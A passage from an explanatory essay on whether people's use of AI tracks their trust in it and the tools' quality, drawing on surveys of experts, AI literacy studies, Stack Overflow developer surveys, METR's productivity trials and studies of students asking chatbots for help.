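Experts weigh benefits about three times as heavily as risks in their overall ratings, and the public about twice as heavily. This difference in weighting hardly affects the gap between the two groups' average ratings. Applying the experts' equation to the public's ratings of risk and benefit gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual overall rating. On average, then, the groups disagree because they rate the risks and benefits differently, not because experts give risk less weight.

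The sample of experts is weak. The researchers contacted about 450 people through their own networks and public email addresses, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 they kept, 62 described their knowledge of AI as basic or "well-informed" rather than expert. The experts were also younger than the public sample, and 93 were men, which could explain some of the gap. Like Pew's experts, they had careers in AI. Petrova (2026) adds in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the answers date from early 2023, when chatbots were new and constantly in the news.

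### Lower literacy and greater receptivity

People can be optimistic about AI's effect on a country without wanting to use it themselves. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) studied people's inclination to use AI, which they call receptivity. Their seven studies mostly found that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it. Most people who were asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

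In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or half a point for ten more correct answers. Another study compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI where more of the population had AI skills, even after accounting for the country's level of development.

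Tully and colleagues explain this by comparing AI to a magic trick, which is less impressive to someone who knows how it works. People who can't imagine how software could predict which jokes others will laugh at may think it has a sense of humour, and feel awe, while those who know about pattern matching don't need that explanation. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores found AI more magical and felt more awe, which statistically accounted for their greater receptivity.

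The people with higher scores in that study thought AI was more capable and feared it less, yet were slightly less inclined to use it. A person's confidence in AI's abilities and their wish to use it can therefore move in opposite directions. The pattern also depended on the task. For tasks that seem to need only qualities people share with machines, such as logic, people with higher scores preferred AI more than people with lower scores did. (The studies measured literacy but didn't change it, so they don't show that teaching people about AI would put them off.)

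In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the study that measured past use. In that study, 401 online workers reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool, and Tully and colleagues averaged the answers. When the tools were separated, the link between literacy and use was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and whether it was statistically significant depended on which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for. For the other four (image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps), people one standard deviation higher in literacy had about 32% lower odds of ever having used a given tool. The averaged result mainly shows that people with lower literacy scores had tried a wider range of less common products.

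The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies, and the undergraduates' answers were about a chatbot. But random clicking could also explain the result among online workers, since someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and also claim to use tools that most people have never opened. Tully and colleagues used an attention check at the start, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

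By contrast, *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* cites studies in which people who scored higher on knowledge tests were more willing to use medical AI or more supportive of self-driving vehicles. These results may be compatible with Tully and colleagues' findings if people don't think of those tasks as distinctly human.

Some of the conflict probably comes from how researchers measure literacy. In a survey of 205 nursing students described in *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, scores on a literacy rating scale correlated at 0.32 to 0.52 with positive attitudes to AI. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), chatbot users rated their own knowledge of the technology well above non-users. But *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) combined three comparisons of self-ratings with test scores, all from one research programme,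 and found a correlation of only 0.055. Studies that rely on self-ratings may largely measure confidence, which could come from using AI. Downes, in *Curmudgucation*, objects that Tully and colleagues' result depends entirely on how one defines AI literacy, but this is also true of the results that contradict it.

### Developers who can check the output

Software developers are a useful group to study because they have domain expertise and can often test an AI system's output by running it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Respondents choose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, and may not represent all developers. Stack Overflow also sells its data for use in AI systems.

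According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

The newest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), had 30,903 responses. About 14,300 people answered the question on trust:

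| Trust in AI output at work | Share |
| --- | --- |
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI in 2026, up from 31% the year before. The 87% includes everyone except those who distrust AI for most tasks or gave no view. The two years don't seem comparable, because the answer options changed. Almost half of respondents in 2026 chose the option about trusting output they can easily verify. A developer who checks every answer is avoiding the risk that trust involves, so the 2026 figures are poor evidence that trust has recovered.

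Heavy use is perfectly compatible with this caution. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand, and an AI system's version takes 5 minutes to request and check and is right 70% of the time. A developer who rewrites the failures by hand spends an average of 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 14 minutes per function. If checking catches every mistake, using AI saves time whenever:

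time to request and check < chance that the output is right × time to do the task by hand

A developer can save time with a system that fails often, as long as its failures are easy to see. This may be why 67% of people developing with AI used it to write code in areas they knew, while only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. In a live system, a mistake may not show until it affects customers.

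### Feeling faster

Developers may not know whether AI saves them time. The nonprofit METR tested this in 2025. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they thought AI was speeding them up. They could check each piece of code, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. The physicians who believed in a useless drug had a similar problem, though they had untreated patients for comparison. The developers' familiarity with the projects may also have made AI less helpful, because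 there was less time to save on tasks they could already do quickly.

The tools in that trial are now very old, and METR has tried to update the result. It began another experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, gives the figures for 57 developers and over 800 tasks:

| Developers | Estimated change in task time with AI | Plausible range |
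| --- | --- | --- |
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the estimates would understate its benefit, so METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger.

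The refusals show how attached developers had become to AI, but they don't alone prove that it was saving time, since the developers in the first trial also felt faster. Some may find the work less tiring with AI, which would be a good reason to use it even if it saved no time.

### Trusting the teacher but asking the chatbot

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) asked eight graduate students in computer science to compare explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI, and to discuss where they go for help. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, which they said invented facts and was bad at mathematics, but they relied more on AI.

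The students avoided asking people they trusted partly because they feared looking incompetent, and one didn't want to bother the teaching assistants. AI was also available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another admitted to probably using it more than they should because they could check things without being judged.

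Pal and colleagues studied eight students from one field, so they can't show how common this is, and they relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. They infer that making AI more accurate, or better at indicating uncertainty, may not change how much such students use it. They suggest that a chatbot could instead help students phrase questions for a teaching assistant, and that universities could offer anonymous ways to ask for help.

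Money can have the same effect as embarrassment. Suppose the tenant from earlier will get her £600 deposit back only if she receives the right advice. A lawyer who charges £200 is right 95% of the time, and a free chatbot 75%. On average she ends up with £370 if she sees the lawyer (0.95 × 600 − 200) and £450 if she asks the chatbot (0.75 × 600). She should use the chatbot even though she rightly trusts the lawyer more. If the deposit were £2,000, the lawyer would be the better choice, at £1,700 compared with £1,500, although she would trust each of them as much as before.

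People may also turn to AI because they distrust the people they could ask instead. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports a study in which 55 Colombian students chose whom to consult in 30 imaginary situations. They chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI system 28% of the time, and those with less trust in people were more likely to choose AI. The sample is small for the number of factors examined, and the students never had to act on their choices. Still, both student studies suggest that whether people use AI depends partly on what they think of the alternatives, including how it feels to ask.

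### Whether adoption shows that trust is warranted

Inferring that AI deserves trust because so many people keep using it depends on two assumptions: that people use what they trust, and that their trust follows the system's quality. The argument for this inference is that people learn from experience and would drop a system that kept failing them.

For many of the people described here, how much they use a source doesn't match how much they trust it. Developers used AI more in 2025 than in 2024 but trusted it less. The students in Pal and colleagues' study relied most on the source they trusted least. Other people have no choice, because their employer or bank adopted the system. Even when people can choose, a certification label can make them more willing to use a system without improving it.

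The second assumption also needs support, because users can learn only from failures they notice. The expert developers in METR's study saw every line of code and still misjudged whether AI was helping them. Stated trust isn't a reliable guide to quality either, since developers' trust in the accuracy of models fell between 2024 and 2025 even though the models improved, perhaps because developers were trying them on harder work. Low use doesn't show that a system is bad, because some people discount good advice. The national security professionals did this with advice from any source.

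Adoption is better evidence of a tool's quality when users quickly see failures, can easily leave, and have an alternative that is about as cheap and convenient. Developers choosing between two coding assistants come fairly close to meeting these conditions. If most of them switch to one that costs the same, it probably writes better code, or at least code that looks better on a first check. Developers also prefer using AI on familiar code to using it on live systems, which suggests that they consider how easily they can catch a mistake.

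A company could apply the causal test to adoption by giving some users a worse model for harmless tasks and measuring whether they used it less. Developers would probably notice within days if their programs stopped working. People asking about housing law might keep using the model as much as before, in which case the number of users would be very weak evidence that the advice was right.
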